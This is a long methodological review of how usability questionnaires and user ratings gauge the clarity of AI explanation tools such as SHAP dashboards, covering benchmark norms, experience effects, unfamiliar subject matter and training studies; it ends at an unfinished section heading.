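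SUS scores run from 0 to 100 because that range resembles a percentage and is easier to communicate, according to *A Comparison of SUS, UMUX-LITE, and UEQ-S*. The resemblance can mislead readers, because UXPA's article puts a score of 70 at about the 56th percentile, slightly better than the typical product. ExCritique and its spreadsheet-style alternative both scored close to 70, so they were fairly ordinary by this standard.

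The SUS is also a poor measure of understanding. The same article reports that people who saw a website for five seconds gave it scores statistically indistinguishable from those of people who had spent ten minutes on two tasks. Five seconds is too short to work out what a SHAP chart means. The scores predicted only about 10% of task performance.

The PSSUQ separates ease of learning from clarity of information somewhat better. Its Information Quality subscale covers error messages, recovery from mistakes, and whether information is easy to find, clear and easy to understand. The statement about whether the system was easy to learn belongs to the System Usefulness subscale. But "information" includes help messages and documentation, so even the Information Quality subscale is not specifically about explanations.

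In the IBM study, System Usefulness (2.70) was slightly better than the earlier average of 2.80 that Galanti and colleagues quote, and Information Quality (3.07) was slightly worse than its earlier average of 3.02. One might have expected the reverse if learning the module had been the participants' main difficulty. This is only weak evidence that it wasn't, because both differences are tiny and only one of the eight System Usefulness statements is about learning.

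Anyone comparing PSSUQ scores should also check whether higher or lower is better. *Usability and User Experience Assessment of Health Care Conversational Agents*, a systematic review, lists a total of 6.0 as above average. In the IBM study, where lower was better, 6.0 would have been a very poor result.

### The IBM scores against their norms

Galanti and colleagues described the module's perspicuity score of 1.24 as just below average, but the score is too imprecise to support this. With a standard deviation of 1.20 and 20 participants, the 95% confidence interval is:

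1.24 ± 2.093 × 1.20/√20 = 1.24 ± 0.56, or 0.68 to 1.80

The multiplier, 2.093, is the usual one for a sample of 20. The table gives the perspicuity cut-offs in two versions of the UEQ benchmark. Schrepp and colleagues published the first, and Prafiantini and colleagues reproduce the second.

| Category | 2017 version (246 products) | Later version (468 studies) |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1.90 or more | 2.00 or more |
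| Good | 1.56 to 1.89 | 1.73 to 1.99 |
| Above average | 1.08 to 1.55 | 1.20 to 1.72 |
| Below average | 0.64 to 1.07 | 0.72 to 1.19 |
| Bad | Below 0.64 | Below 0.72 |

The interval runs from "below average" to "good" in the 2017 version and from "bad" to "good" in the later one. The score of 1.24 is above average in both, but in the later version it is only 0.04 above the boundary.

The authors used a version with 452 studies. Its cut-offs were probably close to those of the 468-study version, which fit the labels the authors gave the other five scales. The 2017 cut-offs do not fit, because they would make the module's stimulation score "excellent" instead of "good" and its novelty score "good" instead of "above average". The label "below average" for perspicuity would be right only if the boundary in the 452-study version were above 1.24, higher than in either of the other versions. That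 is possible, but the label may be a mistake.

If so, the perspicuity score may not be low, and the participants' newness would not be needed to explain it. Perspicuity is still the module's weakest scale relative to the benchmark, because it is the closest of the six to the below-average category in both versions. Schrepp and colleagues also recommend that a new product reach at least "good" on every scale, because users' expectations have risen over time. The module misses that target for perspicuity in both versions.

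The choice of version can change the label in other studies too. *Usability evaluation of a glove-type wearable device for efficient biometric collection* applies the 2017 cut-offs. A perspicuity score of 1.10 would be above average under those cut-offs but below average under the ones Prafiantini and colleagues used. Researchers should therefore report both the version they used and the score itself.

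Schrepp and colleagues say that 20 to 30 users usually give a fairly stable result, but this depends on how much the users agree. In Schrepp's handbook, a standard deviation above 1.01 counts as low agreement, and the IBM participants' was 1.20. At that level, even 30 people would leave a margin of error of about 0.45 on either side, nearly the width of the "above average" category in 2017. Reducing the margin to 0.25 would take about 90 people, more than most studies of domain experts can recruit.

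The benchmark may also lack suitable products for comparison. The 2017 version included 100 business applications and 64 web shops or services, and used the same cut-offs for all of them. Schrepp and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, since people may expect different things from different kinds of product. A dashboard for process analysts could reasonably be harder to learn than a web shop. A benchmark of specialist analytical software would be more informative, and so would scores for the same dashboard with and without the explanations.

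The PSSUQ norms raise similar problems. The Interface Quality score of 2.82 falls just outside the range that Galanti and colleagues quote, but that range is a 99% confidence interval for the average of earlier studies. It shows roughly where the average lies, so many acceptable products would fall outside it. The module's own 95% interval, calculated in the same way as for perspicuity, is 2.17 to 3.47, so the interface could be better than average, average or clearly worse.

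The interval for Information Quality is 2.32 to 3.82. Galanti and colleagues nonetheless take the PSSUQ results to mean that the explanations had no major intelligibility problems. The subscale is too general and the estimate too imprecise to support that conclusion. Participants' attempts to say what a bar meant are better evidence, and fewer than half of them were fully correct.

### Questionnaires about explanations

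Some questionnaires are about the explanation instead of the software. The Explanation Satisfaction Scale, by Hoffman and colleagues, includes items on whether an explanation is satisfying, complete and detailed enough. The System Causability Scale, by Holzinger and colleagues, has ten statements modelled on the SUS and is scored from 0 to 1. Some of its statements still concern learning, such as whether people needed support to understand the explanations and whether most people would learn to understand them quickly. A low rating on these is easier to interpret because they are about learning to understand the explanations, not learning to use the software.

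Alabi, Almangush and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Usability and Quality of Explanations*, used the SUS and the System Causability Scale to test a website they had developed to predict whether early tongue cancer will return. Of the 16 people they invited, 11 responded: five cancer researchers, three machine-learning researchers, a pathologist, a radiologist and a surgeon.

Nine of the 11 participants disagreed that using the site required technical support or a lot of learning. Seven agreed with the statement that Alabi and colleagues treated as a measure of clarity, and seven with the one they treated as a measure of completeness. At least two people therefore found the site easy to learn without agreeing that it was clear. This difference is small, but it would not have been visible in a single combined score.

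The labels "clarity" and "completeness" are debatable. In Holzinger and colleagues' original scale, the statement for clarity is about receiving explanations in a timely and efficient way, and the one for completeness is about being able to change the level of detail. Someone could agree with both and still not understand the explanation.

The average on the System Causability Scale was 0.74. Alabi and colleagues propose that developers consider changes to a tool that scores between 0.5 and 0.7, and rebuild one that scores lower. They do not base these thresholds on other tools' scores, so 0.74 cannot show whether the website explains its predictions better or worse than most. All the respondents had recently published research on machine learning in oral or head and neck cancer, so they may have found the site clearer than most doctors would.

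### Ten clinicians rate individual explanations

Researchers can ask about each explanation as people see it, instead of asking them to judge the whole tool at once. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* did this in 2025 with ten clinicians from a hospital in Pavia, five specialising in infectious diseases and five in emergency medicine. They first watched a recorded video on how to read the explanations. Each clinician then considered ten real Covid-19 patients and the models' predictions of whether each patient needed a hospital bed or could be treated at home.

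Every case came with three explanations. One was a SHAP chart, one was a small decision tree that doctors could read as a series of if-then rules, and one was a Bayesian network, a diagram of how the model relates the patient's characteristics to one another. For each explanation, the clinicians rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree):

- "I find the explanation intuitively understandable."
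- "The explanation helps me take a proper decision about the case at hand."

The researchers adapted only two statements from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, to avoid overwhelming the clinicians. This still produced 600 ratings, because ten clinicians rated three explanations for each of ten cases on both statements.

SHAP scored highest on both statements and the Bayesian network lowest. A single rating of the whole system would have hidden these differences. The clinicians also seem to have distinguished "understandable" from "helpful". Correlations between ratings on the two statements were generally above 0.45, but for the decision tree the correlation was only 0.17 among emergency doctors, so how understandable they found a tree was a poor guide to whether they thought it helped with the decision.

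The researchers paired each infectious-disease specialist with an emergency doctor of similar experience and gave both the same cases. No pair reached moderate agreement (a weighted kappa of at least 0.4) on any kind of explanation. An average rating from ten people could therefore change considerably with a different ten, and how understandable an explanation is depends partly on the reader.

Ratings of individual explanations can also depend on how well participants were taught to read them. The researchers note that the Bayesian network's low ratings could reflect the explanation itself or inadequate instruction in the video. To find out which, they would have needed to check whether the clinicians could read the diagram correctly. IBM's perspicuity score leaves much the same uncertainty, but about the whole tool rather than one kind of explanation.

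High ratings also did not mean that the clinicians used the explanations to catch errors. Half the predictions were wrong, meaning that they differed from the hospital's decision at the time, yet the clinicians agreed with 86% of all predictions, so they accepted at least 36 of the 50 wrong ones. Nobody judged the cases without the explanations, so the explanations may not have caused this. The researchers always showed the correct predictions first, which may have encouraged the clinicians to trust the later ones. Many of the wrong predictions may also have concerned borderline patients.

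### Standard questionnaires and purpose-made questions

The main advantage of a standard questionnaire is that other people have used it. UXPA's article cites a reliability of 0.92 out of a maximum of 1 for the SUS, which means that people answer its statements very consistently. The UEQ's developers tested theirs with 144 participants in usability tests and 722 in an online survey. Norms let a researcher roughly compare a score of 60 or 1.24 with other products' scores. Without norms, an average of 4 out of 6 for "intuitively understandable" is hard to judge, except against another explanation in the same study.

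The SUS and UEQ have no questions about what a prediction means, why the model made it or when it might be wrong. A developer who needs to know whether analysts understand the current-cost bar will learn almost nothing from a perspicuity score, however reliable it is.

Researchers can make purpose-made questions as specific as they like, but nobody has checked how people interpret them. "Intuitively understandable", for example, could mean that the chart was easy to read, that the reasons matched the doctor's own, or just that it looked simple. With only a single statement, researchers also can't check whether a person's answers are consistent.

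Adapting a standard questionnaire can lose the advantages of both a standard questionnaire and a purpose-built one. Alabi and colleagues reworded the SUS statements to suit their study and then analysed selected ones. Their results can no longer be meaningfully compared with the SUS average of 68, and the new wording needs its own testing. The Trail Making Test study took a more cautious approach, keeping the standard SUS scoring but not using any cut-off for acceptable usability.

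It is better to combine an unaltered standard questionnaire, reported item by item, with a few separate questions about particular explanations. In the IBM study, participants could have rated the clarity of the bars for closures by the bank and current cost immediately after saying what each one meant. If they had rated only the current-cost bar as unclear, that bar would have needed to be redesigned or removed. Low ratings for every bar would have suggested a problem with the chart or with the eight-minute introduction. If a participant had described a bar wrongly and then rated it as clear, the researchers would have found a misunderstanding that a questionnaire alone cannot detect.

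## Why people new to a tool rate it as less clear

Galanti and colleagues thought the dashboard's perspicuity score probably reflected how new it was to the participants. This is plausible because experienced users usually rate a product as more usable than newcomers do, but that difference has several possible explanations. Newcomers may give low ratings because they are still learning, in which case their ratings should rise with practice. Ratings from experienced users may also be high because people who disliked the product have stopped using it, and then practice may not raise newcomers' ratings.

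### Four possible causes

Suppose an analyst who has never seen the IBM dashboard has to find the most frequent influencer. She compares the lengths of the bars, searches the table of cases, and eventually notices that some bars are darker than others. If a researcher then asks her whether the software was easy to learn, she will remember the search, but a colleague who did the same search two years ago probably won't. Their ratings could differ even if both answer honestly, because people only have to learn the dashboard once.

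She may also not know the software's conventions. Darker colours often mean larger values on maps and charts, so she could reasonably assume the darkest bar shows the strongest influence. This would make her answer wrong, but it would lower her rating only if she noticed a problem.

Newcomers may also be unable to tell which part of a tool is confusing them, because the layout, the explanations and the model are all new to them. When a bar in a SHAP chart makes no sense, the cause could be a badly worded label, a misunderstanding of SHAP or a strange prediction. Experienced users can rule out some of these causes, but a newcomer may rate the whole tool as confusing.

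Finally, the causation may run the other way, with people's opinions of a tool determining how much experience they get. Suppose 100 people try a tool, and half of them rate it 60 out of 100 while the other half rate it 80. Nobody ever changes their mind. A year later, 40 of the people who gave it 80 still use it, but only 10 of those who gave it 60. The average rating was 70 when everyone was new. Among the remaining users it is:

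(40 × 80 + 10 × 60) / 50 = 76

Experience appears to be worth six points, although it has not improved anyone's opinion.

### Oilfield specialists

The most relevant evidence on domain experts comes from *The Effect of Experience on System Usability Scale Ratings* (McLellan, Muddimer and Peres, 2012). The researchers collected SUS scores from 262 users of two related oilfield products, one web-based and one for the desktop. Before trying the new versions, participants said whether they had no, limited or extensive experience with the software. They rated the software after training and use, which could last a week or much longer.

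People with extensive experience gave scores 15% to 16% higher than people with none, and the pattern was similar for both products. Scores from people with limited experience did not differ significantly from those of people with none. Experience accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, so people with similar experience still disagreed a good deal.

The paper's table of comparisons contradicts itself, probably because two labels are the wrong way round:

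| Comparison as printed | Difference in SUS points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Extensive minus some | 9.85 | 5.6 to 14.1 |
| Extensive minus never | 6.62 | 2.1 to 11.1 |
| Some minus never | 3.24 | −0.9 to 7.4 |

The first two rows imply that people with some experience gave scores about 3.2 points lower than people with none. In the third row their scores are 3.2 points higher, which is consistent with scores rising with experience, as they did according to the text. The rows and the text agree if the gap between extensive and no experience is 9.85 points and the gap between extensive and some experience is 6.62.

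The percentages also suggest that the gap is 9.85 points rather than 6.62. If 9.85 points is 15% to 16% of the newcomers' average score, that average is between 62 and 66, which is believable. A gap of 6.62 points would put the average between 41 and 44, which would mean the products were very poor.

On the corrected reading, newcomers' scores averaged in the low or middle 60s and experienced users' scores in the low or middle 70s. The same software could therefore score below the SUS average of 68 with newcomers and above it with experienced users.

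The people with no earlier experience had been through the training before they rated the software, so they were no longer complete beginners. A clear gap still separated their ratings from those of experienced users. The gap may have been wider before the training, but nobody collected ratings then.

The two SUS statements about learning received the lowest scores of the ten, which fits the idea that people's ratings reflect the effort of learning. If that effort lowered newcomers' scores, they should have scored those two statements in particular lower than experienced users did. The paper does not make that comparison, and its published averages for individual statements combine all levels of experience.

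### Liking a product and using it

McLellan and colleagues compared different people, so they can't rule out that some specialists had used the software more because they liked it. Kollmorgen, Schrepp and Thomaschewski raise this problem in *Impact of Usage Behaviour on the User Experience of Netflix, Microsoft Powerpoint*. They surveyed users of four products in late 2021 and analysed 338 responses. Frequent users gave higher ratings, but the researchers note that people presumably use a product more often only if it offers a good experience.

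Their figures allow a rough check of this, because people choose some of these products more freely than others. The table compares the average SUS scores of people who used each product "not very frequently" with those of people who used it several times a week. It leaves out daily users because only two or three people used PowerPoint, Zoom or BigBlueButton every day.

| Product | Not very frequent | Several times a week | Difference |
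|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix | 70.3 | 87.2 | 16.9 |
| Zoom | 72.6 | 82.9 | 10.3 |
| PowerPoint | 69.0 | 75.4 | 6.3 |
| BigBlueButton | 70.7 | 72.5 | 1.8 |

The gap is largest for Netflix, which people watch by choice. It is smallest for BigBlueButton, a video-conferencing tool used mainly in education, where students presumably have to use whatever their lecturers pick. If frequent use alone made people like a product, BigBlueButton should have a gap similar to that of Zoom, which does much the same job, but Zoom's is much larger. This suggests, though only tentatively, that much of the gap for popular products comes from people abandoning what they dislike. Some of the groups are tiny (about nine people rarely used Netflix).

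This is probably less of a problem for the oilfield products, because specialists often have to use the software their employer provides. It could still matter if people who disliked the software used it as little as possible.

Researchers can avoid the problem by deciding how much experience people get. In two studies, Borsci, Federici and colleagues (2015, *Assessing user satisfaction in the era of user experience*) varied how long people used a website before rating it. This significantly affected scores on the SUS and on two shorter questionnaires, UMUX and UMUX-LITE. Earlier liking for the website cannot easily explain the result, so at least part of the link between experience and ratings seems to be causal. However, a website is usually much easier to learn than an explanation tool, so the size of the effect could be quite different.

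Following the same people over time is another way to reduce the problem. McLellan and colleagues cite an eight-week study by Mendoza and Novick, in which users' frustration fell as they became more proficient.

A newcomer's low rating may be valid and worth keeping. In *Impact of Pre-Study Exploration on System Usability Scale and Task Success Rates*, Chandran, Forbes and colleagues (2017) tested the instruments and central display of a car. Some participants first explored them freely for a few minutes, some did a couple of guided tasks, and others did neither. Ratings from people who had not explored were repeatable and correlated well with outside measures of quality.

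Whether first impressions matter depends on how people will use the product. Someone who rents a car has to work the controls right away, but an analyst who will use a dashboard for years can tolerate a difficult first week. McLellan and colleagues therefore recommend testing with people whose experience matches that of the intended users.

### Blaming the wrong part of the tool

The studies by Borsci and colleagues also provide some evidence that newcomers have trouble separating different kinds of difficulty. Among people with less experience of the website, answers to the ten SUS statements tended to rise and fall together, forming a single scale. Answers from more experienced people formed two groups, presumably the same two that earlier analyses had found, with the two learning statements separate from the other eight.

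Newcomers' answers to the learning statements may mostly reflect their overall impression of a product, so looking at those statements separately may not show why they gave it a low score. The same could be true of the four word pairs in the UEQ's perspicuity scale, though the studies did not test the UEQ.

Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, show where some of the confusion comes from. They watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists use SHAP charts to examine a model that predicted who survived the sinking of the Titanic. They classified participants mainly by an objective test of AI literacy, and the novices also rated themselves less familiar with interpretability tools (2.7 out of 7, compared with 4.3 for the experts).

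The novices asked about the charts' conventions, including what the colours meant, what range the axes covered, and whether purple meant the same thing in two different kinds of chart. They called the denser charts "cluttered" and "confusing at first", and tended to misread them early in the session and then gradually improve. One novice remembered a chart as showing that men were more likely to survive than women, when it showed the opposite, and thought an individual prediction agreed with it. A misreading like this might not lower someone's rating of the chart.

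Several experts, by contrast, blamed SHAP for faults in the data or the model, and only two correctly distinguished the explanations from what was being explained. So people who know machine learning can still blame the wrong part of a tool. An expert who rates an explanation as unclear or unhelpful may actually be objecting to the model.

General experience with computers may also affect how informative ratings are. Kissel (1995), in *The Effect of Computer Experience on Subjective and Objective Software Usability Measures*, asked 12 people to look up customers' account numbers with three interfaces. Five rated a scrolling list best, although people were fastest with a menu. Familiarity with different types of software accounted for 62% of the variation in how well people's ratings matched their performance. Kissel suggested relying on experienced evaluators when only ratings are available.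 This is reasonable, but the evidence is weak because, with only 12 people, a regression that selects among several measures of experience can easily find a strong relationship by chance.

### Unfamiliar subject matter

Lack of subject knowledge can affect ratings very differently from lack of experience with the tool. In *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022), 96 English speakers judged whether a neural network had correctly labelled handwritten digits, some in familiar Arabic numerals and others in Kannada, a script used in southern India. Everyone saw both scripts, in varied order, on screens that worked the same way. Each label came with three similar images from the network's training data as an explanation. The network had mislabelled 9 of the 21 digits in each script.

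| | Arabic numerals | Kannada numerals |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels recognised as correct | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong labels recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Helpfulness of explanations for correct labels (1–5) | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Helpfulness of explanations for wrong labels (1–5) | 3.49 | 3.71 |

The percentages leave out answers at the midpoint of the scale. Participants recognised fewer than half of the errors in the unfamiliar script, yet their ratings of trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the familiar and unfamiliar scripts. They also spent about 15 seconds on each wrong label in both scripts, even though they found those in the unfamiliar script harder to judge.

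People rated explanations of wrong labels as, if anything, slightly more helpful in the script they could not read. Ford and Keane suggest that people rate explanations as more helpful when the task feels easier. Someone who doesn't know that a Kannada numeral is mislabelled sees three similar images and has little reason to object.

This combination is more dangerous than a low rating from someone new to the software, who may underrate something that will be clear after a few weeks. Someone new to the subject may be satisfied with explanations that fail to reveal errors. A team that tests a medical tool on students instead of doctors could get reassuring ratings for this reason, although recognising digits is far simpler than reading a scan, and doctors' training covers much more than telling similar images apart.

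The IBM participants had limited knowledge of account closures, so they could have found it harder to notice an implausible influencer. The Kannada results suggest that this would not necessarily have lowered their ratings.

### Newcomers to machine learning

People who know little about machine learning may even rate explanations more highly than experts do. In *Explaining AI Without Code*, Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026) tested explanations in DashAI, which lets people train models without programming. Ten machine-learning novices and ten experts used a SHAP chart for individual predictions, a ranking of the inputs that mattered most to the model's performance, and a chart of how predictions change with one input.

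Success rates on the five explanation tasks ranged from 80% to 100%, with the SHAP task the hardest. Novices were more satisfied with the explanations, while experts were more likely to find them incomplete or lacking in detail. The difference was not quite significant (p = 0.082), perhaps partly because the researchers divided people's average scores into high and low before comparing the groups. This discards information, which makes a difference harder to detect in a study of only 20 people.

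Knowledge may raise people's expectations, which would explain the difference. A novice may be pleased to learn which inputs matter, whereas an expert wants to know how the software calculated the chart and when it might mislead. In the Titanic study, novices preferred simple bar charts and experts preferred denser ones, which gave them more room to draw their own conclusions. Experts can therefore find a chart too simple even when novices find it clear.

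The novices in that study were enthusiastic and also more accurate than the experts, answering 80.9% of ten multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 74.2%. Naqvi and colleagues attribute this to the novices inspecting the charts more thoroughly. Novices also spent 12.1% of their session on the SHAP tutorial, while experts spent 8.7%.

With only 23 people, the difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. The published averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval from about 8 points in the experts' favour to 21 points in the novices' favour. The questions also mostly tested careful reading of the charts, and novices tended to accept what they read in the charts as the truth about the model. They might have done worse if the explanations had been misleading.

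These results suggest another possible explanation for IBM's perspicuity score. At least five of the 20 participants were students of data science or a related field, and they may have judged the explanations more critically than other analysts would. Readers cannot check this because Galanti and colleagues reported participants' knowledge of process mining but not of machine learning. Rizzi and colleagues had already found that knowledge of machine learning affects how process analysts read and use explanation charts.

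### The newcomers who failed task 13

The best evidence in the IBM study that newness caused trouble comes from task 13, on the darkest bar. Five of the six people who failed it had never used IBM's suite. The study doesn't report how many of the 20 participants were newcomers, so it's unclear how strong this evidence is.

Suppose that *n* of them were new to the suite and that this had no effect on who failed. There are 38,760 ways to choose six people from 20, all equally likely. Writing C(*n*, *k*) for the number of ways to choose *k* people from *n*, the chance that at least five of the six are newcomers is:

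[C(*n*, 5) × (20 − *n*) + C(*n*, 6)] / C(20, 6)

With 14 newcomers, this is (2,002 × 6 + 3,003) / 38,760, or about 39%. The table gives the result for several hypothetical numbers.

| Newcomers among the 20 (hypothetical) | Newcomers who failed | Others who failed | Chance of at least five newcomers among the six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 63% | 8% | 2% |
| 10 | 50% | 10% | 7% |
| 12 | 42% | 13% | 19% |
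| 14 | 36% | 17% | 39% |
| 16 | 31% | 25% | 66% |

The pattern would be fairly convincing if eight participants were newcomers, but worthless as evidence if 16 were. If most were newcomers, which means at least 11, the probability of seeing the pattern by chance is 12% or more. The number could be lower, because the paper's phrase "not particularly familiar" might also cover people who had used the suite once or twice.

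The two arguments about newness therefore conflict. If many participants were new to the suite, that would help to explain a low perspicuity score for the whole group, but it would make the result of task 13 unremarkable. The task 13 result would be more striking if only a few were new, but most participants would then have had some experience of the suite, and newness would explain less of the low score.

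Galanti and colleagues reported the split between newcomers and others only for task 13. With 18 tasks, some are likely to show an uneven split by chance. Task 18 could have provided a second test, because it also asked for the most frequent influencer, but among completed cases. Four people failed it. If nearly all of them were also newcomers, the colour convention would be a more convincing explanation, especially if some were not among the six who failed task 13.

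Even a reliable difference might not be due to experience with the suite. The students may have been less likely than the employees to have used it, but they probably also differed in age and work experience. The colour convention is still a sensible explanation because there is a clear reason why it would confuse newcomers, though the numbers add only modest support.

### How much newness could explain

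In the oilfield results, the gap between people with extensive experience and people with none was about 10 points on a 100-point scale. The same share of the UEQ's six-point range is 0.6, which would raise the module's perspicuity score from 1.24 to about 1.8. The two questionnaires measure different things, so this is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, but it shows that being new to a tool could lower its perspicuity score considerably.

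Such an effect would be hard to detect within the IBM study. Limited experience made no clear difference among the oilfield specialists, so comparing people who had used IBM's suite with people who had not would help only if some of the users knew it well. Participants with experience of process-mining tools used them, on average, between "sometimes" and "often", but those tools could have been other companies' products.

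Being new to the suite is also a poor explanation for why participants found task 17 hardest. Familiarity would have helped them understand the layout and colours, but not why a case's current cost appeared as a reason for its predicted total cost. An experienced user could well have found that bar confusing too.

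## What brief training changes and how to test it

Galanti and colleagues thought that a short training phase would help people new to the IBM module. But their participants had already watched an eight-minute video, so it is unclear what more training, or a different kind, would add. There is some evidence that training makes people slightly more accurate when they work with explanations, but much less on whether it makes a tool seem clearer to domain experts.

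### What training can teach

Training for an explanation tool can cover where things are in the interface, how to read an explanation, and when the model fails. In the IBM module, a lesson on the interface would show analysts how to sort the influencers or open a single case. A lesson on reading would teach them that a bar describes the model's prediction, not the cost itself. A lesson on failures would show them cases that cost far more or less than predicted, so they learn which predictions to check.

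The IBM video mostly covered how to use the interface. Participants could usually find a value afterwards, but fewer than half of their explanations of what a bar meant were fully correct. Another video about the interface probably wouldn't improve their understanding much, though it might raise the perspicuity score by making the software easier to learn.

A lesson on reading SHAP charts would need to be more than a paragraph of text. In *Enhancing ML Model Interpretability* (2025), people saw a SHAP chart about a battery's condition with a basic explanation of SHAP values and the model's inputs, but less proficient users still had trouble interpreting the chart. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), which asked experts about explanations under the EU's data-protection law, one expert called a SHAP plot "too difficult for me". Some others understood the model overall but wanted to know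 more about the individual inputs. Better descriptions of the inputs would address that need, but a lesson on charts would not.

General knowledge of AI may not be enough either. *Explained, yet misunderstood* (2025) tested explanations of hiring recommendations on HR managers. A list of important features improved objective understanding mainly among managers with high AI literacy. Yet those managers understood less overall, possibly because they were overconfident, so it is unclear whether lessons in AI would help the others. The groups may also have differed in other ways, because the study did not assign anyone to training.

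### From a 90-second video to a full day

In *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026), 131 lay participants had to plan a family's day without enough time for every activity, and could ask the software why some activities clashed. For training, they watched a 90-second video and then had up to ten minutes to practise on a toy example with eight activities. The main task had 19 activities and 224 conflicts, and lasted up to 15 minutes.

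One group asked questions in a chat and the other chose them from a fixed list. The chat users rated the explanations significantly better for helping them improve their plans and for making the task less difficult, but their plans scored only slightly higher, averaging 20.8 out of 27 compared with 20.5. Both groups had the same training, so the study can't show what the training contributed.

Participants may have learned a rule from the toy example that didn't work in the main task. They could solve the toy example by dropping the least valuable activity in each of two conflicts, but the best plan in the main task gave up a drink with friends, which was among the most valuable activities. Practice cases should be hard enough to show people where a simple rule stops working.

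Other studies add feedback on each practice answer. In *CoAX* (2026), participants completed a tutorial, answered screening questions and then did two sessions, each starting with ten practice predictions of an AI's decisions, with feedback. The study had 335 participants and excluded another 165 people who failed the screening questions, which the paper calls straightforward. So about a third of those screened had not understood the tutorial or not read it properly.

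Without feedback, people may not notice their mistakes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports four experiments in which people discussed questions with an AI. They adjusted their reliance to the quality of its advice only when they were told the right answers. Otherwise, an AI that had been wrong every time was as persuasive as one that had always been right. People who practice freely on a dashboard, without being told the right answers, could also fail to notice their mistakes.

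The kind of feedback determines what people can learn from it. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, participants saw the AI's classification after each practice prediction, and in *Rules or Weights?* they compared their answers with the AI's. Such feedback teaches people to predict the model. To learn when the model is wrong, they also need to see the true outcome.

Longer training is not necessarily better. Simkute (2024), in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, observed five scientists at a research centre that taught its in-house AI software in half-day or full-day workshops. All five had been trained, but three could not open the software they were asked to demonstrate. Installation and typed commands were major obstacles, which lessons on explanations would not remove. One scientist had not understood why each step of the workflow was necessary. Another found the training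 so extensive that using the software seemed like more work.

The workshop team had collected positive exit questionnaires. But its leader told Simkute that they did not check whether people had learned anything.

### Experiments with and without training

The newest controlled experiments test lessons about AI in general. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) compared 141 people who took an interactive lesson, in which they played the part of a language model being trained, with 133 in a control group. The lesson group reported AI literacy a little under 0.6 standard deviations higher. *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025) compared interactive simulations with static lessons. Both formats improved AI literacy in some areas, and the better format depended on the topic. Neither experiment shows whether such lessons help people use an explanation tool.

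In *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) asked people to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones by writers who had only imagined a stay. A simple model could do this with 86% accuracy, partly by using words such as "Chicago", which were more common in the fakes.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 480 online workers to one of five tutorials or to none, with 80 people in each group. One tutorial was a list of guidelines. Three used ten example reviews, chosen in different ways. Participants judged each example, then saw the right answer, the model's prediction and the words that had influenced it. The fifth tutorial combined guidelines with examples. Everyone then judged 20 new reviews without help from the model.

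Accuracy was about 60% after training and lower without it. Only the guidelines and the randomly chosen examples significantly improved accuracy compared with no training, and the differences between groups accounted for about 3% of the variation.

The third experiment is closer to how people use an explanation tool, because the influential words stayed highlighted during the test. Another 480 people saw highlights produced in one of three ways, and half had a tutorial first. Training improved accuracy with all three kinds of highlights, but trained people were still right only about 70% of the time, well below the model's accuracy.

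Participants' opinions of the tutorials were a poor guide to how much they had learned. In the first experiment, 90% of those who had both guidelines and examples called their tutorial useful, the highest share of any group, but their improvement over no training was not significant (p = 0.10). People who saw randomly chosen examples were significantly less likely to call the tutorial useful, but they showed the clearest improvement (p = 0.007). Accuracy did not differ significantly between the tutorials, so these results don't show that random examples are the best method.

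Some of the improvement may also come from participants learning the test rather than how to read explanations. Lai and colleagues interviewed 16 engineering students who had tried the tutorials. Seven of the 12 who had seen examples relied on memorised words or matched patterns. Remembering that "Chicago" suggests a fake review helps only with reviews of Chicago hotels. All 12 were also confused about why the model had highlighted certain words.

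*AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025) found a similar gap in a robotics course. Trainees improved on quizzes about each unit but not significantly on general tests of AI literacy. One of the two cohorts had only 13 trainees, so a moderate improvement could have failed to reach significance. Even so, a trial of training should use questions the lesson has not covered.

None of these experiments had domain experts rate a tool's clarity with and without training. Lai and colleagues tested online workers and asked them only whether the tutorial was useful. Chiang and Yin (2022), in *Exploring the Effects of Machine Learning Literacy Interventions on Laypeople's Reliance*, also studied lay people, focusing on how much they rely on models.

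### Teaching people when the model is wrong

The model had correctly classified all ten example reviews in Lai and colleagues' study, so participants got no practice in catching its errors. The researchers thought the tutorials had failed to establish the right level of trust, and recommended showing a model's weaknesses as well as its strengths.

Training that shows only successes could make people trust a model too much. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the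 figures were 82% and 46%. Every participant saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much those suggestions contributed to the drop in accuracy.

Training does not always increase trust. *Train Yourself as an LLM* reports that trust in AI fell in both groups and suggests this may be because both sets of materials discussed AI's limitations.

*Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents a more systematic way to teach people when to rely on an AI. An algorithm finds groups of similar cases in which people's earlier use of the AI needed correcting. A language model describes each group, and new users learn these descriptions as rules before they start. In tests on recognising objects in images and answering questions, the method could make people working with an AI more accurate.

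The same lesson can help some people and harm others. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) tested a tutorial that showed people that an AI could be wrong. Overall, the tutorial made no significant difference to their reliance or performance. Afterwards, people who had overestimated their own performance relied on the AI more appropriately, while those who had underestimated themselves relied on it less appropriately. Domain experts could differ in the same way, so researchers should ask them before training how well they think they can do the task.

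*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* recommends that clinicians train in simulations with deliberately wrong AI advice, and that they make their own assessment before looking at the AI's. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) proposes having people debug an AI system. Process analysts could train in a similar way on completed cases, by estimating the cost, looking at the prediction and its explanation, and then seeing the actual cost.

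### Training or a better dashboard
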